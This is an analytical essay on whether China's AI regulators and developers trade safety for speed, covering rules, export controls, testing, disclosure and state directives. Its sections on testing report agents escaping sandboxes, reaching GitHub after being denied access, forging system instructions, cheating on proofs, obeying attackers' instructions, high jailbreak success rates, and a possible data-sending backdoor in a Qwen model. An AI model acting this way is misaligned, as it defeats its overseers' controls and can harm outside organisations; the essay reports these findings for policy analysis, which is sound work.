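In March 2025 Chinese regulators adopted rules requiring providers to label AI-generated content with a visible notice for users and a hidden mark in the file. The rules took effect that September. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration has since punished popular apps, including the video editor Jianying, for breaking them. Rules on services that imitate human companions followed on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. By the end of October only one such service had completed the national filing.

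These measures protect users from deception and emotional dependence, but they wouldn't stop a model from helping a hacker. The rules for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are more relevant. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to Outlook India, it calls on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and it leaves the final decision with the user.

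Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. On 3 November an official of the economic planning ministry said the ministry was speeding up legislation to cover AI models from development to operation, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. He promised companies transition periods and room for supervised experiments, and said they would have to disclose safety incidents.

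A reckless government could issue many of these documents. The May policy is general, the agent standard is still a draft, and Beijing is pressing every industry to adopt AI under its "AI Plus" plan while it writes these rules. Still, a mandatory standard takes developers time to meet and gives officials grounds to block a launch, so a government that wanted to remove obstacles would be less likely to issue one. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could also extend the filing assessment from what a model says to what it can do with only new standards, not a new law. If regulators did that, filing would become a real check on dangerous abilities, and later changes to the procedure would be far more informative than they are now.

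### The proposal to restrict exports of advanced models

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Of these, 23 concern AI: six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover AI tools for cyberattacks and for writing malicious code, where these target critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The list was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary rule required exporters to register such exports beforehand from the first day, even for deals already under way.

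For large models, any one of three thresholds would trigger the licence requirement, as ChinaTalk (2026) explains in a close reading of the draft:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train the model. No Chinese model had reached this by October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, among them Kimi K3.
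- The model ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, amount of use or training efficiency. The draft doesn't name whose ranking counts.

The Commerce Ministry justified the planned AI export curbs on safety grounds, saying that criminals or other hostile groups might use the technology against critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Commercial and strategic motives would explain the curbs at least as well. ChinaTalk describes the rules on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and says China has used the list in recent years to gain leverage from industries it dominates, such as rare earths.

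The draft would also barely restrict the most dangerous kind of release. It wouldn't apply to technology that is already public or to foreigners who use a Chinese model online, and exports of open-source technology would qualify for streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing. And it wouldn't stop a developer from launching a powerful model inside China. Its strongest safety measure is the ban on attack tools.

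Developers seem to have reacted to the proposed export ban. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship model without publishing the parameters. The timing suggests that government signals mattered, but American companies had already been restricting their strongest hacking models for months, and Alibaba also benefits commercially from keeping its parameters private.

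However, the proposal exempts what is already public, which ChinaTalk sees as an incentive for companies to publish models above the thresholds before the list becomes final. A cluster of very large Chinese releases around the turn of the year could therefore be a side effect of stricter rules rather than evidence of recklessness.

### Looser rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's developers are further from the frontier than China's, so the EU can also serve as an example of a laggard. Its AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to meet duties such as risk management and a formal assessment before they go on the market. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mills reports.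 The technical standards companies need to comply were running late, and European politicians were also worried about competitiveness. The delay did not affect the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

The EU's loosening is in one respect clearer than China's in 2023, because the EU postponed duties that were already law. It also fits Singer and Sheehan's idea that governments relax rules when they feel behind.

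But the United States, which leads in AI, has done the same. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. In May 2026 he was due to sign a new order, which would have set up voluntary government testing of powerful models 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed about two weeks later, on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days, as Sheehan recounts.

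Washington then demanded more than its own order required. Hogue-Spears describes how the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request and did not release it broadly until 9 July. Governments can therefore demand more than their written rules require, and this may also be true of Beijing. China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about restricting foreign access to their best models, three months before it published any proposal.

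Leading and lagging governments both weaken draft rules under pressure from industry, so China's softening of its rules in 2023 is little evidence that it is trading safety for speed. Sheehan also doubts that Beijing needs to loosen its rules, because China narrowed the gap during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules. He credits talent, capital and computing power more than policy. If officials exempted a flagship model from a test that weaker models still had to pass, ordinary lobbying would be a much less likely explanation, especially if they had already seen the model fail.

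## Are developers in the lagging state testing less before release?

As far as outsiders can tell, Chinese developers test for dangerous abilities less thoroughly than the most careful American ones, and they publish less of what they find. Neither fact shows that they are trading safety for speed, which would mean dropping checks they used to run or allowing less time for them. The public record up to late 2026 contains no clear case of a Chinese developer doing either, and several have added precautions since August 2026.

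Three findings are easy to confuse:

- Little testing: the developer checks for few dangers and always has. It may lack staff, chips or interest.
- Less testing than before: the developer has dropped or shortened its checks, although its models are no safer than they were. Only this finding suggests a trade.
- Unpublished testing: the developer runs the checks but keeps the results to itself, perhaps to protect trade secrets or because the authorities prefer it.

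Outsiders mostly see published results, so it is hard for them to tell whether a laboratory is testing less or only publishing less. Suppose a laboratory's report on one model covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and its report on the next covers only cyberattacks. The laboratory may have skipped the other two tests, or it may have run them and left out the results. Fuller reports are just as ambiguous, because a laboratory that starts publishing test results may have been running the tests all along.

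### Promises, grades and technical papers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. The signatures don't show how much testing any company did. The commitments are more useful as a baseline, because a company that later closed its safety team would be breaking its commitment.

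The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts mark each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Zhipu and DeepSeek both got an F in July 2025 and a D in December 2025, when Alibaba's cloud division joined the index with a D−. That December, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, but the American companies xAI and Meta also got a D.

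The grades therefore separate three American companies from everyone else more clearly than they separate the two countries. They also reward disclosure, so a company that tests a great deal in private would still do badly. The institute cautioned in July 2025 that its criteria suit Western self-regulation better than a system where the state already sets binding rules. The rise from F to D is the opposite of what a cut in safety work should produce, though it may reflect better paperwork. The July edition also found that, of seven companies, only the three with the best grades reported substantive tests for abilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks.

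Some testing of Chinese models happens outside the companies that build them. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research group Concordia AI published a framework with two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line that calls for stronger safeguards and a red line that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for risks including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It reported that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line on biological and chemical risks. These tests don't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba checked before launch.

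China also lacked a public body that routinely tested frontier models, at least in mid-2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association calls itself the counterpart of the British and American institutes, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up for independent testing.

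Developers' own technical papers have more detail. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed what Chinese papers from 2026 disclose about agents that misbehave. Xiaomi, Zhipu and DeepSeek all reported that agents had used network access in their sandboxes (isolated test environments) to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after the system denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems, but did not mention the model's tendency to look for answers outside the sandbox. MiniMax openly reported that its models cheated on mathematical proofs, but did not mention sandbox escapes.

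In late September Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure how many attempts succeeded.

So Chinese developers look for some loss-of-control problems, and some publish embarrassing results. These accounts cover biological risks much less. None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking another organisation, but this is weak evidence that no such incidents have happened. As Colville notes, Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, not to the public.

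A developer can publish less for reasons unrelated to testing. Zhipu, for example, published a ledger of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, claiming that it listed only flaws that were already public. The company later removed the ledger and announced that future findings would go through state databases. Someone who counted Zhipu's public findings would see a drop and might conclude that the company had stopped looking for flaws.

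### What outside testers found

Government testers can examine a model without relying on what its developer publishes. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's malicious instructions than agents built on the American models.

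DeepSeek's own technical papers report a finding similar to CAISI's. This matters because a sceptic might suspect CAISI of looking for faults, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, the papers show that jailbreaks succeeded against DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as against equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem, but the group's researcher got instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon from DeepSeek's R1 on the company's own website within about five minutes. This was an informal trial by one organisation, which also got such instructions from an Alibaba model. China's strict content rules had evidently not forced either company to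 fix this old and well-known weakness.

Other American evaluations mostly measured ability. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which produced the estimate of an eight-month lag, found its best results in mathematics, software engineering and natural science. Such results would help to judge a developer's testing only if one also knew what the developer had checked.

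The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with credit for each stage reached. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also once took over a simulated corporate network completely, while GLM-5.2 got only to step 11 of 32 on average. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations.

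Other developers' models had weak safeguards, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Two weeks after the joint assessment, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a cybersecurity test environment developed by the British institute. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* describes the model as bypassing the sandbox to reach information outside the test. The event was less dramatic than that sounds, because the environment was misconfigured and let the model reach a list of selected websites. Kimi K3 went to one of them, GitHub. Ding and Anderson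 point out that it did not try to break into other companies' systems.

The Chinese model's exit from its test environment is poor evidence of recklessness for another reason. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) lists similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If models from the leading country's best-funded laboratories also leave their test environments, a Chinese model doing so hardly changes the probability that its developer was reckless. It does show that testers everywhere need to check the test environment as carefully as the model.

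### Does a weak safeguard score mean short testing?

A developer can find a problem through testing and still release the model without safeguards to reduce it, so a high rate of compliance with malicious requests is not evidence of how much the developer tested. A model that complies with 94% of such requests might come from a laboratory that never checked, one that checked for a day, or one that checked for months and launched anyway.

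DeepSeek's published jailbreak figures rule out the first possibility for at least one model, since the company measured the weakness itself. If it did so before launch, it knowingly released a model that was easier to misuse than its rivals' models. That would be a serious criticism, but recklessness also requires DeepSeek's standards to have fallen, and nobody has shown that its previous models resisted jailbreaks better. DeepSeek addresses the weakness with a separate control system, which protects only people who use its own service, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can leave the system out.

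A low refusal rate can be a considered decision. Refusals are easy to strip out of an open-weight model, so a developer might sensibly focus on removing dangerous knowledge from the training data instead. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model refused no questions on safety grounds. But Moonshot had measured the model's attack skills and tried to lower them, which the refusal rate alone would not have shown.

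Safeguard scores are more useful for tracking one developer over time with the same test. If CAISI's jailbreak succeeded on 94% of requests to one DeepSeek model and 60% to the next, the developer would probably have put more work into safeguards. A rise in the success rate would be worrying, especially if the company had also gained staff and chips. Testers would have to use equally strong jailbreaks each time, because an old one stops working once developers learn to block it.

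### The precautions of autumn 2026

Between August and November 2026, five of the largest Chinese developers announced different kinds of precautions. The table compares the announcement dates with 16 October, when Beijing published its export proposal.

| Developer | Precaution | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the parameters | August, about two months before the proposal |
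| ByteDance | Set up a separate safety department in Seed, its AI research unit | Reported on 13 October, three days before |
| Moonshot | Removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Announced on 24 October, eight days after |
| Tencent | Filtered material on attack techniques out of Hy4's training data | Early November, almost three weeks after |
| Alibaba | Released its newest flagship Qwen model without the parameters | Reported in November |

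Moonshot gave the most detail. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in tuning, but kept general programming material. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the figures. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post without a full technical report.

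The filtering achieved less than the headlines suggested. Kimi K3 had scored 33 on the same test, so K3.1 Pro was still far better at attacking software, and the filtering removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain. Artificial Analysis also gave K3.1 Pro the highest cyber score of any open-weight model. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports Moonshot's explanation that better general programming data had improved the model's hacking too. The filtering may have been limited partly because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, whose knowledge later filtering could not remove.

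Tencent's approach was similar. It filtered out material on exploiting flaws, taking software apart and breaking into systems, and limited the remaining cybersecurity material to defensive content, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent's statement also mentioned biological risks. Filtering isn't testing, but a developer has to run tests to find out whether the filtering worked. A laboratory in a great hurry would probably skip a check like Moonshot's comparison of two versions.

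ByteDance's change is more directly relevant to testing. Chinese developers had mostly left safety to company-wide compliance departments. ByteDance's new department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness, reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, and will cover the safety of agents as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will also work with outside evaluators, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that no frontier laboratory in China had previously set up such a department.

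Some of this is reorganisation, since the department absorbs an existing responsible-AI team and part of the chat model team. But ByteDance also set out to recruit ten safety researchers and promised the department computing power comparable to what its frontier model teams get, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. If ByteDance keeps that promise, outsiders should eventually see more tests in the reports on its models.

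### State pressure, customers or caution?

The dates only partly fit Ding and Anderson's suggestion that the companies weakened their models' hacking skills because of the export proposal. Zhipu and ByteDance acted before the proposal came out. Moonshot announced its model eight days afterwards, which is hardly enough time to filter the data, train the model, and train a second version for comparison. Tencent had less than three weeks.

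The companies could still have been reacting to earlier government signals, such as the July meeting with three of them about foreign access. That month, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts had warned regulation might change soon. Companies that expected new rules on hacking tools had good reason to prepare. State pressure explains the cyber measures better than it explains ByteDance's plans for biological and nuclear risks, which the AI bans in the draft export list do not cover.

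Commercial motives best explain Alibaba's decision to keep its parameters private. It can then charge everyone who uses the model, and it loses nothing by calling the decision responsible. ByteDance's staff also make a business argument for safety, which they say decides whether a model can be used on a large scale. Moonshot's commercial incentives conflicted, because customers who defend networks want strong hacking skills, while publicity about attacks could frighten others off. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

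Genuine caution is harder to demonstrate, but the summer's incidents gave developers new reasons for it. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. At a government-backed internet conference the same month, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open release could amplify safety problems and said the company was exploring limits on some abilities. Chinese companies may also have followed the American ones that were already restricting such models. That would fit the race experiment in which volunteers tended to copy an opponent's last move, though here the companies would be copying a safer one.

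All three explanations, in any mixture, make it less likely that Chinese developers were dropping precautions to catch up in late 2026. The evidence is only moderate, because most of the measures required little sacrifice. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking skill and still had the strongest open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' cyber tests. Delaying a flagship model for months because of a bad test result would be a much larger sacrifice.

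### American developers as the comparison

The clearest report of shorter testing anywhere concerns the leader. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change and a promise to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, a leading developer had stated in advance that a competitor's carelessness might lower its own standard. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way.

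American developers have also published late. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and released one the following month. An analyst who assumes that unpublished tests were never run would have to count this delay against the leading country too.

Since then, American practice has moved towards more checking before the strongest models reach the public, at least for cyberattack risks. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and let selected organisations use it for defensive work. The voluntary government review introduced in June 2026 can last 30 days, compared with the week that some testers of OpenAI's o3 reportedly had. There is no public figure for how long OpenAI now gives its testers, so we can't tell whether it has reversed the 2025 cut.

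American laboratories have disclosed more about their failures, but partly under pressure from others. OpenAI and Anthropic described how their agents had attacked outside systems in 2026, although no comprehensive federal law required it. In the best-known case, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which had been attacked, told the public before OpenAI published its own account. A Chinese victim would normally report to the authorities, so a similar incident in China could stay hidden. Colville argues that this makes public disclosure by both developers and victims less reliable there. For the same reason, a lack of reported Chinese incidents should barely lower an analyst's estimate of how many there have been.

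### Why a missed test costs more with open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct mistakes after release by watching for misuse, banning users, improving the filters or withdrawing the model. UK AISI points out that publishing the parameters permanently removes these options, since people can copy the model, strip out its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them.

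Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's models contain 100 dangerous faults and that testing before release finds 80 of them. If the models stay on the developer's servers and monitoring later catches 15 of the other 20, five remain. If the developer publishes the parameters, all 20 remain, and it would have had to find 95 before release to leave only five. An open developer therefore needs more thorough testing than a closed one to reach the same level of safety, and a laggard that relies on open release gives up more safety by testing less.

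The tests also have to be different, because a refusal during a test proves little if a user can remove it. The developer should test a version deliberately retrained for harm. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, training one of them to do as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks to estimate the worst case. It had delayed the release in July to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that parameters can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI's approach is a useful standard for Chinese releases, although OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models and could afford the wait better than Moonshot could.

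The timing of outside tests also matters. Frontier Security reported Kimi K3's exit from the test environment on 6 August, ten days after the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish the parameters. A more serious finding would have come too late. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 5 November, 12 days after announcing the model, compared with the 11 days planned for K3. Outside testers therefore had about as much time as planned for K3, even though the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test had risen from 33 to 81.

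Moonshot says in its defence that it aims not to publish parameters that would push the absolute frontier of cyber ability. A lagging developer can reasonably argue that attackers gain less from its model when stronger ones exist, and that defenders have had months to prepare. UK AISI measured that preparation time at four to seven months for earlier open-weight models. But the argument weakens as the gap closes, and K3.1 Pro was only three points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important benchmark. A model that matches the frontier without extending it can still give everyone abilities that only a few supervised users had before.

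Low prices add to the risk because an attacker who can run a cheap model privately can afford many more failed attempts. UK AISI estimated that tasks both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some faults are too rare for ordinary testing to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That month Colville described a possible example, in which researchers at Cohere Labs found that a downloadable Qwen model tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in Beijing in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Other security companies reproduced the behaviour and thought it more likely an accident of training than a deliberate backdoor. A tester would need to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95%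 chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000. Alibaba could easily have tested the model carefully and missed the behaviour, and it can't correct the copies that people have already downloaded.

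## Do government orders to accelerate show a willingness to accept danger?

Published orders are the easiest of the five signs to observe, but governments tell officials to hurry with almost everything. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of China's main policy document, Beijing also wants to accelerate satellite internet, emergency water supplies and the "Building of a Healthy China". Counting mentions of AI doesn't help much, since one analysis of the plan found 30 and another 52. To judge whether an order shows a willingness to accept danger, an analyst has to look at what it asks for and what happens to people who don't carry it out.

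### Five questions to ask of a directive

- Does it speed up frontier research or everyday use? Chatbots in tax offices can cause errors and leaks, but an order to build more capable models is more likely to produce new abilities to attack networks or evade control. The division isn't clean, because an agent with access to a hospital's systems can do a lot of damage without being the world's best model.
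- Does it set dates or quotas? A deadline makes it more costly to stop and repair a model after a bad test result.
- Does it bring money or computing power? Extra resources can pay for testing as well as training. A developer that gets a deadline without them has to save time somewhere.
- Does it waive a check? An exemption from a safety assessment is the closest a published order can come to accepting danger openly.
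- Does the government punish officials for slowness or for accidents?

Penalties can lead an official to accept danger without any order to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official must decide whether to let an untested agent control a city's traffic lights. Missing the adoption quota would cost him 10,000 yuan, and an accident would cost him 100,000 yuan. He puts the chance of an accident at 5%, so its expected cost is 5,000 yuan and he approves the agent. If an accident would instead cost him 300,000 yuan, its expected cost would be 15,000 yuan and he would wait for the tests.

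### The 2017 plan to lead the world

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out to seize a "major strategic opportunity" and build a "first-mover advantage" in the opening of its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*). China was to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covered frontier research and set target dates, both of which an analyst looking for recklessness would expect to find.

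But the cabinet did not waive any checks, because China had no filing procedure for AI models in 2017. It also asked for the country's first AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's risks by 2025.

No crash programme followed. In December 2024, seven years after the cabinet had ordered the country to take the lead, The Diplomat described Beijing as more hands-off than the stakes would suggest, mostly coordinating and regulating. Many Chinese researchers told the commentator Benjamin Todd that Beijing had yet to "wake up" to the importance of AI. Even an ambitious target with dates is therefore weak evidence that a state is rushing.

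### "AI Plus" and its quotas

The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about everyday use of AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for "the penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, and selling more of them does not require a better frontier model. A separate manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, sets a goal of three to five general-purpose models in deep use in factories, and China already has more models than that to choose from.

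The cabinet did not define the penetration rate. If it means the share of people who use generative AI, China had reached about 50% in June 2026, with 700 million users in a population of 1.4 billion. Adding another 100 million users every six months, as it did in the first half of the year, would bring the share to about 71% by the end of 2027, so meeting the 70% quota would require little more than current growth. If the rate instead means the share of people or companies using agents that carry out long tasks, reaching 70% would be much harder, and could tempt officials to approve systems too early.

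The policy promises more public funding, patient investors and a better national computing network, but names no sums. Two phrases could be read as relaxing checks:

- The cabinet wants to "refine application trial-and-error and fault tolerance management systems." This comes in a passage about pilot sites and business applications, so it probably protects people whose projects fail. It could also excuse people whose projects cause harm.
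- It also wants to "optimize AI-related security assessment and filing management systems." To optimize could mean to shorten, to simplify or to improve. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* describes the general approach as flexible and tiered, which would mean lighter checks for harmless services and heavier ones for risky services.

The regulators' later actions are better evidence than the wording. They introduced a detailed testing standard in November 2025 and a policy on AI agents in May 2026, so "optimize" has not so far meant removing requirements.

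The cabinet named no penalty for missing the quotas and told provinces to adapt the policy to local conditions. Some set more ambitious targets than Beijing's. Chongqing's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) sets targets of more than 70% by 2026 and more than 80% by 2027, reaching the national target a year early and then exceeding it by ten points. The municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets 2030 as the date for basically completing the city's safety governance system. National rules apply in the meantime, but Chongqing plans for wide use of AI about three years before it expects to finish its own safeguards.

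Local competition of this kind has already caused waste. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consulting firm Trivium China says local governments raced to build data centres to hit targets, often without regard to power supply or demand. Beijing responded in October 2026 with guidelines from the Party and the cabinet that promise to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. This threat gives local officials a reason to build fewer data centres, but not necessarily to test AI agents for longer.

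### Chips and AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, promises "extraordinary measures", a phrase that MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects to China's bid to lead in AI and quantum technology. In EUCLERA's translation, the government will "adopt unconventional measures to drive decisive breakthroughs" in technologies including integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and biomanufacturing. The list includes the chips that AI models run on, but not the models themselves. The methods that follow are open competitions for projects, prizes and subsidies paid after a result, none of which shortens a safety test. The plan's priorities for AI research, in a separate box, include interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, which would make the models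 easier to check.

The other phrase is "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as translated in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis by Concordia AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Concordia notes that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, without the same connotations. A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, treated the phrase as a declaration. Commenters questioned the translation and traced the term back to the 2017 plan, and one noted that it took up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The phrase comes with no target date, so it is a weak order to accelerate.

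The plan does provide resources. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, lists government purchases of computing services, very large computing clusters and efforts to lower costs for smaller companies. Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres using Chinese processors. He thinks the state shapes companies' incentives but does not tell them which models to build. That is much looser control than an order to finish a frontier model by a certain date.

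The plan comes closest to accepting danger in its passage on new industries such as robotics. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains that under "trigger-based regulation" the state lets a technology develop and intervenes quickly when a concrete risk appears. She thinks Beijing has taken a similarly tolerant approach to generative AI. This can work for a delivery robot, which the maker can recall after an accident, but it is a poor way to handle an open-weight model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can recall the copies. According to Concordia, the plan also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, so Beijing is not relying on this method alone for AI models.

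### How official encouragement slowed DeepSeek

China's push for domestic chips shows that a directive can delay a developer. DeepSeek became famous with its R1 model in January 2025 and was expected to release R2 in May. According to a Financial Times report summarised by eWeek, Chinese authorities urged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers working in its offices. It then went back to Nvidia hardware for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model.

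R2 had still not appeared in mid-August. By then, visits to DeepSeek's chatbot site had fallen almost 40% since February, and models from Alibaba and Moonshot had moved up the rankings. The encouragement may explain only part of the delay. The report relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly insisted on taking more time to build a better model. DeepSeek could take that time because a trading fund backed it and it had no outside investors to please.

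Officials apparently put independence from American chips ahead of an early launch by the country's best-known laboratory. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) also reports that Beijing had just warned AI companies against buying Nvidia's H20 chip, citing security and quality concerns. Beijing later discouraged H200 purchases too.

Beijing may still have been racing over a longer period. Washington can't cut off Huawei's chips, so it could be worth losing a few months in 2025 for steadier progress later. The episode also involved no extra safety work. If anything, a failed training run leaves a developer less time to test before its planned launch, though nobody has reported that DeepSeek cut its tests. The encouragement does not seem to have been binding, since DeepSeek returned to Nvidia without any reported punishment.

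### The safety language of the same authorities

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China needed systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The cabinet used almost the same words in "AI Plus" four months later. Concordia found them again in the Five-Year Plan, and Reuters reports them in the guidelines of October 2026. An analyst shouldn't count these as four independent signs of caution, because officials often repeat the leader's phrases.

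Ministries can still infer from the repetition that they are expected to build something, but the early texts let them decide what. "AI Plus" gives percentages and years for its adoption targets but not for its safety clause. The only examples of risk that Concordia found in the Five-Year Plan were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches".

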